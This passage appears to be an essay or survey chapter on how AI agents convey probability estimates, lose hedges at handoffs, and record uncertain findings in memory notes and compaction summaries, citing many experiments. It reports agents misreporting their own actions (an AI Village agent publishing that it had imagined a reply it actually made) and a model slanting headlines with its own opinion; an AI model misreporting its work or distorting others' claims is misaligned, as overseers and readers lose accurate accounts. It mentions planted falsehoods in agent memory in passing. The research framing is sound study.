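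The error also affects what models write. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each saying that scientists found a conclusion "probable". When the conclusion was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the conclusion was that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline misreports what the scientists thought, although many people would prefer it to be cautious because the claim is false. A reader can't tell that ChatGPT has added its own opinion.

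An agent that lets its own opinion affect how it reads someone else's estimate counts that opinion twice. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that a settings change caused an outage, and a colleague who means 70% writes that the change is the "likely" cause. If the agent gives both opinions equal weight, it should arrive at 50%. If its doubts make it read "likely" as 60%, it arrives at 45%, because the same doubts have lowered both its own estimate and its reading of the colleague's. One way to check for this is to give a fresh session the colleague's sentence with the cause replaced by "X", ask what probability the phrase expresses, and compare the answer with the agent's reading.

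All the models in this experiment are now old. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones but deliberately left out the speaker and the statement, so their results don't show whether the error persists.

### From a number to a phrase and back

Petridis and colleagues also measured how much a probability changes when a model turns it into words and back. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. They repeated this 150 times per model.

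| Model | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Llama did worse than a model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50, which would be off by 25 points on average. Some error is unavoidable with a limited vocabulary, because a model that returns only k different numbers is off by at least 25/k points on average, even if it spaces them perfectly. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its minimum possible error was 1.7 points. The rest of its error came from uneven spacing or from inconsistency between the two directions.

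In that test, one model both wrote and read the phrase. When one agent writes a phrase and another reads it, they may also map it to different probabilities. The two chains below use published mappings from several studies, so they illustrate how an estimate can drift but don't measure how often it does.

| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's estimate | 37% | 56% |
| First agent writes | "possible" | "likely" |
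| Second agent reads | 51% | 70% |
| Second agent writes | "about even" | "probable" |
| Third agent reads | 50% | 75% |

In the first chain, the first agent uses "possible" to mean 37%, the human average, and the second reads it as the average for the 19 models. The second agent then picks the phrase with the nearest survey median, and the third reads it as that median. In the second chain, the first agent uses the conversion table from Eikema and colleagues' training method, in which "likely" starts at 55%. The second agent reads the word as its survey median but writes using Kent's table, which the third agent also uses.

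No agent has made an obvious mistake or received new evidence, but the estimates have risen by 13 and 19 points. If the original estimates were right, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.13^2 = 0.017 in the first chain and 0.19^2 = 0.036 in the second. These losses are modest on average, but the higher estimates can change a decision. If the engineers reverse a settings change whenever it is at least 50% likely to be the cause, they would leave it alone at 37% and reverse it at 50%. If the first agent had written "37%" and the others had copied it, the estimate would have stayed at 37%.

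### Words, numbers and fixed scales

Words have the advantage of showing that an estimate is rough. An agent that has read two ambiguous log entries may have no basis for choosing between 60% and 70%, and it can avoid implying that it does by writing "probably". Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers preferred to use words, though listeners preferred numbers. People who are less comfortable with numbers may also misunderstand numerical estimates.

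Numbers can show imprecision too. As Ulmer and colleagues point out, people take multiples of 5 as approximate, so "65%" sounds rougher than "52%". A writer can also give a range, such as "60% to 70%". But a single number can't show how much evidence supports it. An agent may give 50% after a thorough investigation or because it hasn't looked yet. The phrase "about even" doesn't distinguish these cases either, but adding a sentence about the evidence to the number or the phrase does.

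The strongest argument for numbers is that people and agents can score and combine them. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "may well" without deciding what probability it means, so the writer never finds out whether its estimates are too high. Kent complained that such phrases let analysts hint at odds without committing to any. An agent also can't average "a serious possibility" with "fairly likely" without converting both to numbers, which introduces the errors described above.

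Some organisations compromise by using a fixed scale, which keeps the words but assigns each a range of probabilities. The US intelligence community uses seven phrases whose ranges don't overlap. For example, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses overlapping ranges. "Likely" means above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%, so an event with a probability of 95% is both.

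A scale helps only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that the authors could have meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For "very unlikely", an answer of 1% to 15% shares 10 percentage points with the official 5% to 20%. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

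The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the phrases and 66% when the official range followed each phrase in brackets. A link to the full scale or a pop-up with the range made little difference. In an earlier study of IPCC statements, participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight. The 66% figure somewhat understates how well the brackets worked, because a reader who answers 5% to 15% for "very unlikely" is entirely within the official range but gets an overlap of only 67%.

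Different organisations also give the same word different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% at the IPCC and 60% to 90% at NATO. An agent that summarises reports from all three should convert each "likely" using the scale of the organisation that wrote it. This still gives only a range, since NATO's "likely" could mean 61% or 89%.

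EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that readers of the IPCC's phrases tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. An agent can avoid most of these problems by writing "likely (70%)", so that a person can read the word and another agent can copy the number.

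## Passing uncertainty from one agent to another

An agent that writes "likely (70%)" gives the next agent a number to copy, but many messages between agents have no place for a number because the receiver expects a single answer, search query or command. For example, an orchestrator (the agent in charge of a task) often assigns parts of the work to subagents and builds on their replies. If it asks a subagent for the cause of an outage, it receives one cause, even though the subagent may still be considering three.

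### How doubt gets lost at a handoff

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with an agent that has to choose a search query. In one case, the agent gives its preferred query a probability of 95% and two alternatives 3% and 2%. In another, the three queries get 36%, 34% and 30%. The search tool receives the same query both times, so the query can't show whether the alternatives had a combined probability of 5% or 64%.

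A message that leaves out the sender's uncertainty can also make the receiver more confident than the sender was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this confidence laundering. In one of their invented examples, an agent must find out where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next agent treats this as a premise and has no reason to ask about Howard.

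The receiving agent can recover some of the uncertainty by going back to the search results or the server logs. But this repeats the work it delegated, and the agent first needs a reason to suspect the answer. People who oversee the system have the same problem. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human oversight can't restore uncertainty signals that the system's components failed to pass on.

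Measuring the receiver's own uncertainty doesn't recover the sender's either. *Lost in Communication* (ICML 2026) applied four standard uncertainty estimators to a subagent and to the orchestrator that relayed its reply. The experiments used three open-weight models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content stayed the same.

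A likely reason is that these estimators measure a model's confidence in its own output. Suppose a subagent names the settings change as the cause of an outage in 13 of 20 runs, and one of those 13 replies reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator may repeat that reply in all 20 of its own runs, because repeating a sentence in its context is easy. Its sampled confidence would then be 100%, while the subagent's was 65%. Both measurements can be correct, but an engineer who monitors only the orchestrator won't see the subagent's uncertainty.

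*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes that the system track uncertainty by recording which earlier outputs each agent used and calculating the probability that each output is wrong, including errors inherited from other agents. In the simplest such calculation, if a subagent has a 65% chance of being right and the orchestrator has a 98% chance of relaying its answer correctly, the relayed answer has a 0.65 × 0.98 ≈ 64% chance of being right, not 98%. The calculation still depends on a good estimate of the subagent's 65%.

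### Sending an action or a probability

Agents could instead put their uncertainty in the message. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that send only their preferred action with agents that send a probability for each action. It begins with a mathematical model in which two agents, Alice and Bob, hold different clues.

In a version with three clues, each clue is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that option A is right is

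0.50 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

so what a later clue means depends on the earlier ones. Suppose b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. Alice speaks first. The last two terms depend on Bob's clue and average out to zero for her, so she puts A at 70%. Bob can now work out b₁ and lowers the probability to 55%. From Bob's number, Alice works out b₂, adds her other clue and arrives at 45%. Option B is slightly better.

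If they send only actions, Alice says A. Bob also says A, because he still favours it at 55%. With the opposite clue he would have been at 85% and also said A, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and stays at 70%. With these weights, the pair picks the worse option in a quarter of all cases. In those cases, the option they pick is right 45% of the time and the other 55%, so sending only actions lowers accuracy by a modest 2.5 percentage points overall.

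A distorted probability can do more damage. Suppose Bob adds some of Alice's confidence to his own and reports 72% instead of 55%. Alice knows that an accurate Bob would report either 55% or 85%. If she assumes he meant the nearer one, 85%, she infers the wrong clue and becomes 95% confident in A. She would have picked A without his number too, but with less confidence.

| | Alice | Bob | Alice again |
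|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Actions only | A | A | A |
| Bob's probability is too high | 70% | 72% | 95% |

Shi, Hussing and colleagues then tested language models on 6-by-6 mazes. Two agents each saw a different half of the cells. They exchanged four rounds of messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, all now less capable than the best models, each tried 30 mazes ten times.

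For three of the models, sending written probabilities worked about as well as sending only the preferred move, or worse. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with probabilities. The researchers then used 100 mazes with known solutions to train a small network to correct the probabilities in each message. Its inputs were the sender's probabilities and the previous message. Correcting the messages at least doubled the success rate after four rounds.

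Much of this gain may come from knowledge about the mazes. Every path led from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi, Hussing and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any message favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. The rule did about as well as the network for GPT-5.4-nano, but the network was slightly better for GPT-5 after several rounds. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that these models can use small differences in another agent's probabilities, and better evidence that uncorrected probabilities may be no more useful than a message giving only an action.

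### What three reports of 70% add up to

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can leave the receiver unsure how to combine them. Suppose three agents investigate whether a machine is faulty. Each starts with a 50% probability that it is and, after investigating, reports 70%.

If each agent read a different sensor, and the sensors err independently, the orchestrator should multiply the odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and (7/3)³ is about 12.7, so the combined probability is 12.7/13.7, or about 93%. But if all three agents read the same sensor, there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined probability is still 70%.

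| What the three agents read | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| The same sensor | 70% |
| Two sensors, with two agents reading the same one | 84% |
| Three independent sensors | 93% |

The orchestrator receives "70%, 70%, 70%" in all three cases, so it can't tell from the numbers which case it is in. Averaging them gives the right answer only in the top row. Extremizing the forecasts means guessing which case applies. For three forecasts of 70%, a correction with a = 3 treats the evidence as independent and gives 93%. The value that Alur and colleagues used, about 1.73, gives 81%.

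Agents usually share some information and hold some privately. In that case the orchestrator can combine n reports with a corrected rule, as long as the private evidence is independent once one knows the true answer and the shared information:

logit(combined) = sum of the logits of the n reports − (n − 1) × logit(shared)

Here "shared" is the probability that the common information alone supports. Every report includes that information, so adding up the logits counts it n times, and the last term subtracts the extra counts. In the sensor example, the shared probability was 50%, which has a logit of zero, so the last term was zero.

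*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested the rule on a task of this kind. Three agents each had a private sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all of them saw the same inspection result. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault, while all three sensors indicate that the machine is fine. The inspection gives odds of 3, and each agent's sensor multiplies them by 3/7, so each agent correctly reports a 56% probability of a fault. The corrected rule gives 19%, because it counts the inspection once and the three sensors separately. Adding up the logits gives 68% and averaging gives 56%, so both simpler methods wrongly put the probability above 50%.

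Chu and Shen scored the methods by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.693. With the 75% inspection, adding up the logits scored 0.638 and the corrected rule scored 0.398. Double-counting the inspection therefore lost most of the improvement that the corrected rule achieved over always saying 50%.

The rule worked so well because the agents knew how reliable each sensor was and the task guaranteed independence. Two subagents investigating an outage don't know how reliable their evidence is or whether it is independent. They may have read different logs that both depend on the same faulty clock, and if they run on the same model, they may misread their logs in the same way. The orchestrator can at least ask each of them what it read and what it believed beforehand.

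### Sending the evidence

Sometimes no rule for combining probabilities can work. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each connector is equally likely. Neither agent can tell alone whether the order and delivery match, so each correctly reports a 50% chance that they do, whatever it has seen. The reports therefore contain no information about the answer, but sharing the names of the connectors would show whether they match.

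The full version of this task added capacity and temperature requirements. For all three models (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B), combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers on 60 test cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final agent gave 60. The 44 correct answers (73%) are barely better than always answering "no", which would be right 72% of the time because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. The two Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their lost accuracy came entirely from the format.

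Sending evidence is difficult when the sender doesn't know what the receiver needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual listing whether each of 16 or 64 error codes required a repair. A second agent knew which code had appeared. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases for both Qwen models. When the second agent first sent the code, the answer was right in all 100.

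Qwen3.5-9B sometimes sent an empty message instead of the code. Across all the tests in which agents took turns, it made 18 errors on this task, all of them when the code never reached the agent giving the final answer. That agent could only guess, so it should have given a probability of 50%, but in 17 of the 18 cases it gave 0% or 100%. The receiver produced this false confidence itself, because the sender had none to pass on.

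More evidence isn't always better, either. Qwen3.5-27B got 3 of 25 answers wrong when it received a whole manual of 1,024 entries in a compact code and could reason for up to 4,096 tokens. It got all 25 right when the limit was 32,768 tokens. In the maze experiment, Shi, Hussing and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send their full responses, including any reasoning the models had written out. Success fell almost to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes alone when it had the complete map.

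The two studies tested different kinds of message, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether agents should send more than a probability. In Chu and Shen's study, the agents chose short facts and a program copied them exactly. The maze agents sent long free text, and their partners had to find the useful part. Nobody tested a short, exact list of visible maze cells, the closest equivalent to Chu and Shen's facts. Until someone does, the sensible reading is that specific observations are worth sending, though pages of argument may not be.

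An experiment in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) supports sending observations along with an assessment. Its subagents report their state (including progress and uncertainty), the change they request, and supporting evidence from their tools. On GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks, removing any of the three lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Each result is an average of only two runs, so the ranking of the three is less certain than the general benefit of including them.

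In the outage case, a subagent could report 65% for the settings change, 30% for the software update and 5% for anything else. It could add that it had read the database log from 14:00 to 14:20, quote the two entries that mattered and mention that it hadn't checked the network logs. The orchestrator could then have the network logs checked next, and if another subagent cited the same database log, it could avoid counting that evidence twice.

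### A confident report in the AI Village

An agent can have the relevant details and still draw the wrong conclusion, as happened in the AI Village when its agents were writing blogs. On 27 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 replied to a reader's comment on its blog and told the other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistakenly thought the comment was on its own blog, searched its four posts there and found nothing. It then announced the day's fourth "false completion", meaning a task that an agent wrongly believes it has finished.

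Opus responded that it might have imagined its reply. A minute later, it noted that the comment would have been on its own blog, not Sonnet's. When it clicked the comment icon to check, the site opened an empty reply box instead of showing the existing reply. Opus took this as confirmation that it had never replied, told the other agents so, and replied again. It then found both replies on the page. Even then, it published a post about gullibility that said it had imagined the first reply, though the post also mentioned finding an earlier one. Opus corrected the claim only after another reader pointed out that it hadn't imagined anything.

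Sonnet's search was no evidence that Opus hadn't replied, because Sonnet would have found nothing on its own blog whether or not Opus had replied on a different one. If Opus had been 95% sure that it had replied, it should have stayed 95% sure. The empty reply box was no evidence either, because the site opened it even though the reply existed.

Sonnet's message said which posts it had searched. That detail exposed the mistake, and Opus noticed it but still gave weight to Sonnet's conclusion. This is only one case, and the confusing website contributed, so it can't show how often agents give in to a confident colleague. It does suggest that an agent receiving such a report should ask whether the sender would have seen the same thing if the recipient were right.

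### Sending internal representations instead of text

Shi, Zhang and colleagues argue that text can't convey enough about an agent's uncertainty. They propose that the sender attach information from its activations, which they call latent uncertainty, to its answer. The simplest version uses a probe to turn the activations into a risk score. A richer version adds a few vectors to the receiver's input, where words would normally go. In the most direct version, the sender passes on part of its internal state.

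Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. The model wrote a search query, read the web results and answered. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and labelled the question uncertain if the answers were spread widely over the groups. They then tested how well a classifier could recover this label from different kinds of handoff.

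| What the sender passes on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The activations clearly contained information that the other messages lacked. But the experiment can't show that a single number carries too little information, because the label comes from a single number, the spread of the 20 answers. If the sender had passed on that spread, the classifier could have recovered every label, so the score of 0.667 reflects a poor choice of number. The test also measured only whether uncertainty could be detected, not whether a receiving agent made better decisions with the activations than with text.

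The main objection to the proposal is that people couldn't read the messages. An engineer reading the record of an outage investigation would see "the settings change caused it" and a list of several thousand numbers. If the orchestrator then ignored a strong warning in those numbers, nobody could tell from the record. Xia and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty can't support oversight if it stays inside the technical system and never reaches a form that people can use. Shi, Zhang and colleagues accept that their method is harder to interpret and recommend adding a readable summary. But a summary could leave out or contradict what the vectors convey, and a reader would have no easy way to check.

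The method also requires access to the sender's activations, which companies that offer models only through an API don't normally give customers. And the receiver has to be able to use those activations, which is difficult if the two agents run on different models.

The kind of uncertainty in this experiment can instead be passed on as readable text. The classifier that reached 0.874 computes a score from only the sender's answer and activations. Anyone who can run it on the sender's side can add the score to the message, for example as "80% likely that repeated runs would disagree" if someone has calibrated it. The receiver can then detect uncertain answers just as well, and an engineer can read the warning too.

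## Writing notes that a later session will rely on

An agent can often ask the sender to clarify a message, but a later session can't ask the session that wrote a note, because that session has ended. The note therefore has to include any remaining doubt.

### How agents make notes

Some agents keep a scratch file that they rewrite as they work. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version for reading long documents. The model reads up to 5,000 tokens at a time. At each step, it gets the question, its previous note and the new text, and writes a replacement note of up to 1,024 tokens. The prompt includes instructions to keep all relevant details and add useful new ones, but none to record how sure the model is of them.

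Other agents use products such as mem0 and LangMem, in which a language model picks out facts from a conversation and stores them as short statements. A later session searches these statements and may never see the original conversation.

The third method is compaction, or summarising a long working history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reproduces the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The prompt instructs the model to write "a compact, factual summary" with five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers such as file paths and dates. The model must also preserve who said what, including disagreements. The prompt has no instruction to record how confident the agent was in a finding. A model could follow every instruction and still turn a 70% suspicion about the settings change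 into the to-do "roll back the settings change".

OpenClaw's prompt may not be typical in this respect. Min and Chen found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of the 29 compaction prompts they collected, but they didn't check for requests for confidence. The reader of the summary is usually another model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI requests a "handoff summary for another LLM".

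### What a summary can't hold

However well a model writes a summary, there is a limit on what a reader can learn from it. Let s be the true state of the task (such as the real cause of the outage), h the full history and m the note. Since the model writes the note from the history alone, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(s; m) ≤ I(s; h)

Here I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Changing "probably" to "certainly" therefore can't add information about the cause.

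Different histories can also lead to the same note. Liu, Hao and colleagues express this by writing the reader's probability as an average over all the histories that could have produced the note:

P(s | m) = sum over h of P(s | h) × P(h | m)

Suppose an agent writes "The settings change caused it" whenever that is the leading explanation. In 60% of the cases where it writes this, the evidence supports a probability of 95%, and in the other 40% it supports only 55%. A reader who knows the agent's habits but sees only the note should give

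0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79

This is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If the engineers stop investigating once a cause is at least 90% likely, they should stop in the first group and check the software update in the second. But the note is the same in both groups, so they will do the same thing in both.

The expected Brier score also worsens when the note leaves out the right probability, from 0.128 to 0.166 if the reader uses 79%, and to 0.21 if the reader treats the cause as certain. Adding "95%" or "55%" to the note takes only a few tokens and removes the whole loss for this question. It doesn't help with questions the writer didn't anticipate, such as whether the same settings change could have damaged customer records.

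A later session may not notice that something is missing. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent whose context no longer included the record of a fix it had completed. The agent found the new code, didn't remember writing it and concluded that the issue had "already been fixed". It could have used ordinary tools to find out what had happened, but it had no sign that it needed to look.

The paper's system keeps the full history and selects from it again for each user request. In one session, a message about certain functions stayed out of the agent's context for seven turns, then returned when the user named those functions. This works well when a request happens to share words with the missing material. A note can make retrieval more reliable by naming the log or file it came from.

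### From a casual remark to a recorded fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when a memory product records something that later stops being true. In invented conversations, someone mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, is now an administrator. Alice later becomes a viewer again, the lowest of four access levels. The memory products mem0 and LangMem each processed the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the stored notes to decide whether to grant Alice's access requests, deny them or escalate them as uncertain.

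When the conversation included the demotion, both products recorded it and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the demotion happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion in their notes. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's. These rates depend on what Alice asked for, since granting a request that any viewer may make isn't a mistake. The test used four conversations and one deciding model, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

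The notes could have shown how old and how weak the evidence was, even though they couldn't have included a demotion that the product never received. LangMem's note was "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which is misleading when read a month later. mem0's note gave a date, "around June 19, 2026", but the agent still relied on it, so a date doesn't ensure that the reader checks whether a fact still holds.

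Kwon describes the products as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but several remarks in the related tests were casual rather than hedged. One was "Just confirming Alice now has admin access after the reorg". A product that stores this as a fact drops the speaker and the setting, but the remark contained no hedge. A test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence. Zep stored eleven of twelve rumours that someone had become an administrator as plain facts, but did this with none of twelve claims that contained "probably", so whether a hedge is lost depends on the kind of hedge.

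Kwon got better results by changing the extraction prompt to tell the model to keep any hedge or attribution and never make a tentative claim sound more certain. On hearsay, wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%, while escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start, so the prompt didn't just make every note sound doubtful. Keeping hedges doesn't protect against deliberately planted falsehoods, however, because anyone who can write to an agent's memory can state them confidently.

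### How the reader treats a doubtful note

Kwon put a false note about Alice directly into the prompts of five models and varied its wording to see what the deciding agent responds to. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of wrongly granted requests among the five models.

| Wording of the note | Requests wrongly granted |
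|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% for every model |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same claim, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% for every model |
| Alice is "reportedly" an admin | 68–81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0–40% |
| Recorded as an admin, but never verified | 0–1% |

Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of the wording, not to the source. The conclusion about wording is well supported, at least for these cases, but the one about the source goes a little too far. The plain claim already led every model to grant everything an administrator could have, so naming an official source could not raise the rate further. Attributing the claim to an ordinary user could have lowered the rate, but did so substantially only for Haiku. The models therefore made too little allowance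 for a weak source, but the test can't show whether a strong one makes them more confident.

"Reportedly" was almost as persuasive as no hedge, and the models' explanations suggest two reasons. In 19 decisions to grant access on this wording, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty. In 18 of 19, Sonnet pointed out that nobody had verified Alice's clearance but still granted the request. Keeping a hedge in the note is therefore not enough if the agent notices it and acts as if it weren't there. More capable models may do better. Across three kinds of hearsay, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, compared with 54% for GPT-4o-mini.

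One remedy is to keep the claim and add a warning that nobody has verified it. Kwon tested this warning on false notes, where the agent should not have granted access, and on correct notes, where it could safely have decided the request itself. Without the warning, every model wrongly granted 77% of requests on the false notes and escalated none on the correct notes.

| Model | False note with tag: wrongly granted | Correct note with tag: escalated |
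|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The tag didn't reduce mistakes in two models and barely reduced them in a third. Sonnet and Haiku made far fewer mistakes, but they also escalated many requests when the note was correct. A stronger instruction not to trust the note made all five models escalate every request when the note was correct. Kwon calls this abdication, which is somewhat harsh, because a correct unverified note looks exactly like a false one, and an agent with no other evidence can't tell which to trust.

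A later session can tell whether a note is accurate if it has a second source to check. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice's true access level, and told them to check the note against it. All three then decided every one of their 30 requests correctly, with no escalations. The directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what agents do when two sources conflict and either could be out of date. But it does suggest that checking the server logs, the second source for the outage agent's morning session, before the repair will do more good than adding another warning to the note.

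### Keeping a hedge through compaction

A careful note may go through compaction before anyone acts on it, and hedges are easy to cut. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether the format of hedges affects whether they survive. It used 60 invented claims, such as that a patient is allergic to penicillin, according to the patient's adult son and not confirmed against records. Each claim appeared in two versions with the same content. One put the source and the certainty on separate labelled lines, and the other put them in brackets after the claim.

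A model then compressed eight notes, including the one under test, to at most 25 words in one condition and 12 in another. A fresh session of the same model saw only the compressed text and judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared as uncertain or was missing. Each model compressed each version 360 times. The table shows how often the compressed text kept the uncertainty.

| | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside | Claims on which fields did better | Claims on which asides did better |
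|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 38 | 1 |

The labels raised survival by about 15 percentage points in each row. They also changed the mix of errors. When limited to 25 words, Haiku turned 28% of the claims with bracketed asides into plain facts, but only 11% of those with labels. It dropped 52% of the claims with asides and 45% of those with labels. A doubtful claim recorded as fact is usually more dangerous to a later session than a missing one.

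Even labelled uncertainty is often lost in compaction, and long tasks can involve several compactions. With the 25-word limit, the uncertainty survived one round in 44% of cases with labels and 21% with asides. If later rounds had the same rates, only 19% and 4% would survive two. Kwon tested only one round, so the two-round figures are illustrative, but they are still a good reason to keep important findings in a file outside the text that the system compacts.

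Labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points compared with the same information on unlabelled lines. Length didn't explain the benefit, since adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed version made it the longest of all but helped neither model. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences did about as well as labels, though the data are too imprecise to show that the two are equal. Labels did worst when sources disagreed, probably because the format had only one line for the source. An agent with two conflicting reports should give each its own line.

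The limits of 25 and 12 words are extreme, and Kwon claims little benefit when the model has more room. The preprint's history is another reason for caution. Kwon lists nine withdrawn claims, including three that were once in the title. In an early version with ten claims, the effect seemed to be absent in Sonnet. A program error also discarded 6% of the judge's verdicts, many of them on notes that had clearly kept their hedges, and inflated the measured difference from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Kwon deserves credit for disclosing these problems, but they show how easily the choice of examples or a scoring mistake could change the result.

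The last row of the table is the strongest evidence, because Kwon published the prediction and the rule for judging it before running the test. But Kwon also wrote the new claims and hand-checked 50 of the judge's verdicts without a second reviewer. Both preprints come from this one independent researcher and use constructed cases, so their exact percentages may not carry over to other agents.

### When a summary gives the agent something to do

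Min and Chen, working separately, studied notes that mislead agents in a different way. They had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using OpenClaw's prompt for compaction. They set aside nine of the 44 failed runs because the task was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by carrying out an entry in a summary.

The apps' output supported only 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and offered no support for 22. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The condition had disappeared, much as "probably" did in the outage note, and this made the next step look simpler than it was.

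Language models did the tracing, although two independent rounds agreed for every run on whether the agent had followed an entry. The failures were not all independent, since nine of the 35 came from variants of one task. Counting each combination of task type and error pattern once gives 15 out of 19. A larger problem is that agents in successful runs probably followed summary entries too, because an agent with a to-do list mostly works through it. The figure of 29 out of 35 therefore doesn't by itself show that the summaries caused the failures.

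Min and Chen's second experiment is better evidence, because they removed the entries and measured the effect. In their method, source-judged compaction, a separate model estimates the probability that each entry in a new summary contains information from the environment or the previous summary, rather than only a plan, a decision or an interpretation of the task. The system deletes entries below 50% and leaves the others unchanged.

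With GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate set of AppWorld tasks, this raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 64.3% to 73.2%. The share was 78.6% without compaction, so the deletions recovered more than half of the loss from compaction. The share also rose by 2.1 to 7.1 points in the three other combinations of model and benchmark. These experiments forced compaction at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, far below what the models can handle, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

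The method checks an entry's source but not its accuracy. In Min and Chen's sample, 92.2% of the supported entries and 90.6% of the unsupported ones were correct. An entry can also count as supported because it appeared in the previous summary, so a wrong guess that the judge accepts once can serve as its own source the next time. This is another form of the confidence laundering that occurs between agents.

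The judge might reject an honest probability. An estimate such as "70% likely that the settings change caused the outage" is the agent's interpretation of the server logs and doesn't appear in them. If the entry also quotes the log line behind the estimate, it contains information from the environment and should pass. Min and Chen didn't test entries with probabilities, but this is a practical reason to keep an estimate and its basis together.

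### The same finding, written badly and well

Suppose the outage agent ends its afternoon with this note:

> Found the cause of the outage: today's database settings change. Next step: roll it back.

The next morning, "today's" points to the wrong day, the 30% chance of another cause has gone, and the session has a task to carry out. A better note keeps the same finding in a form that the session can check:

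| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
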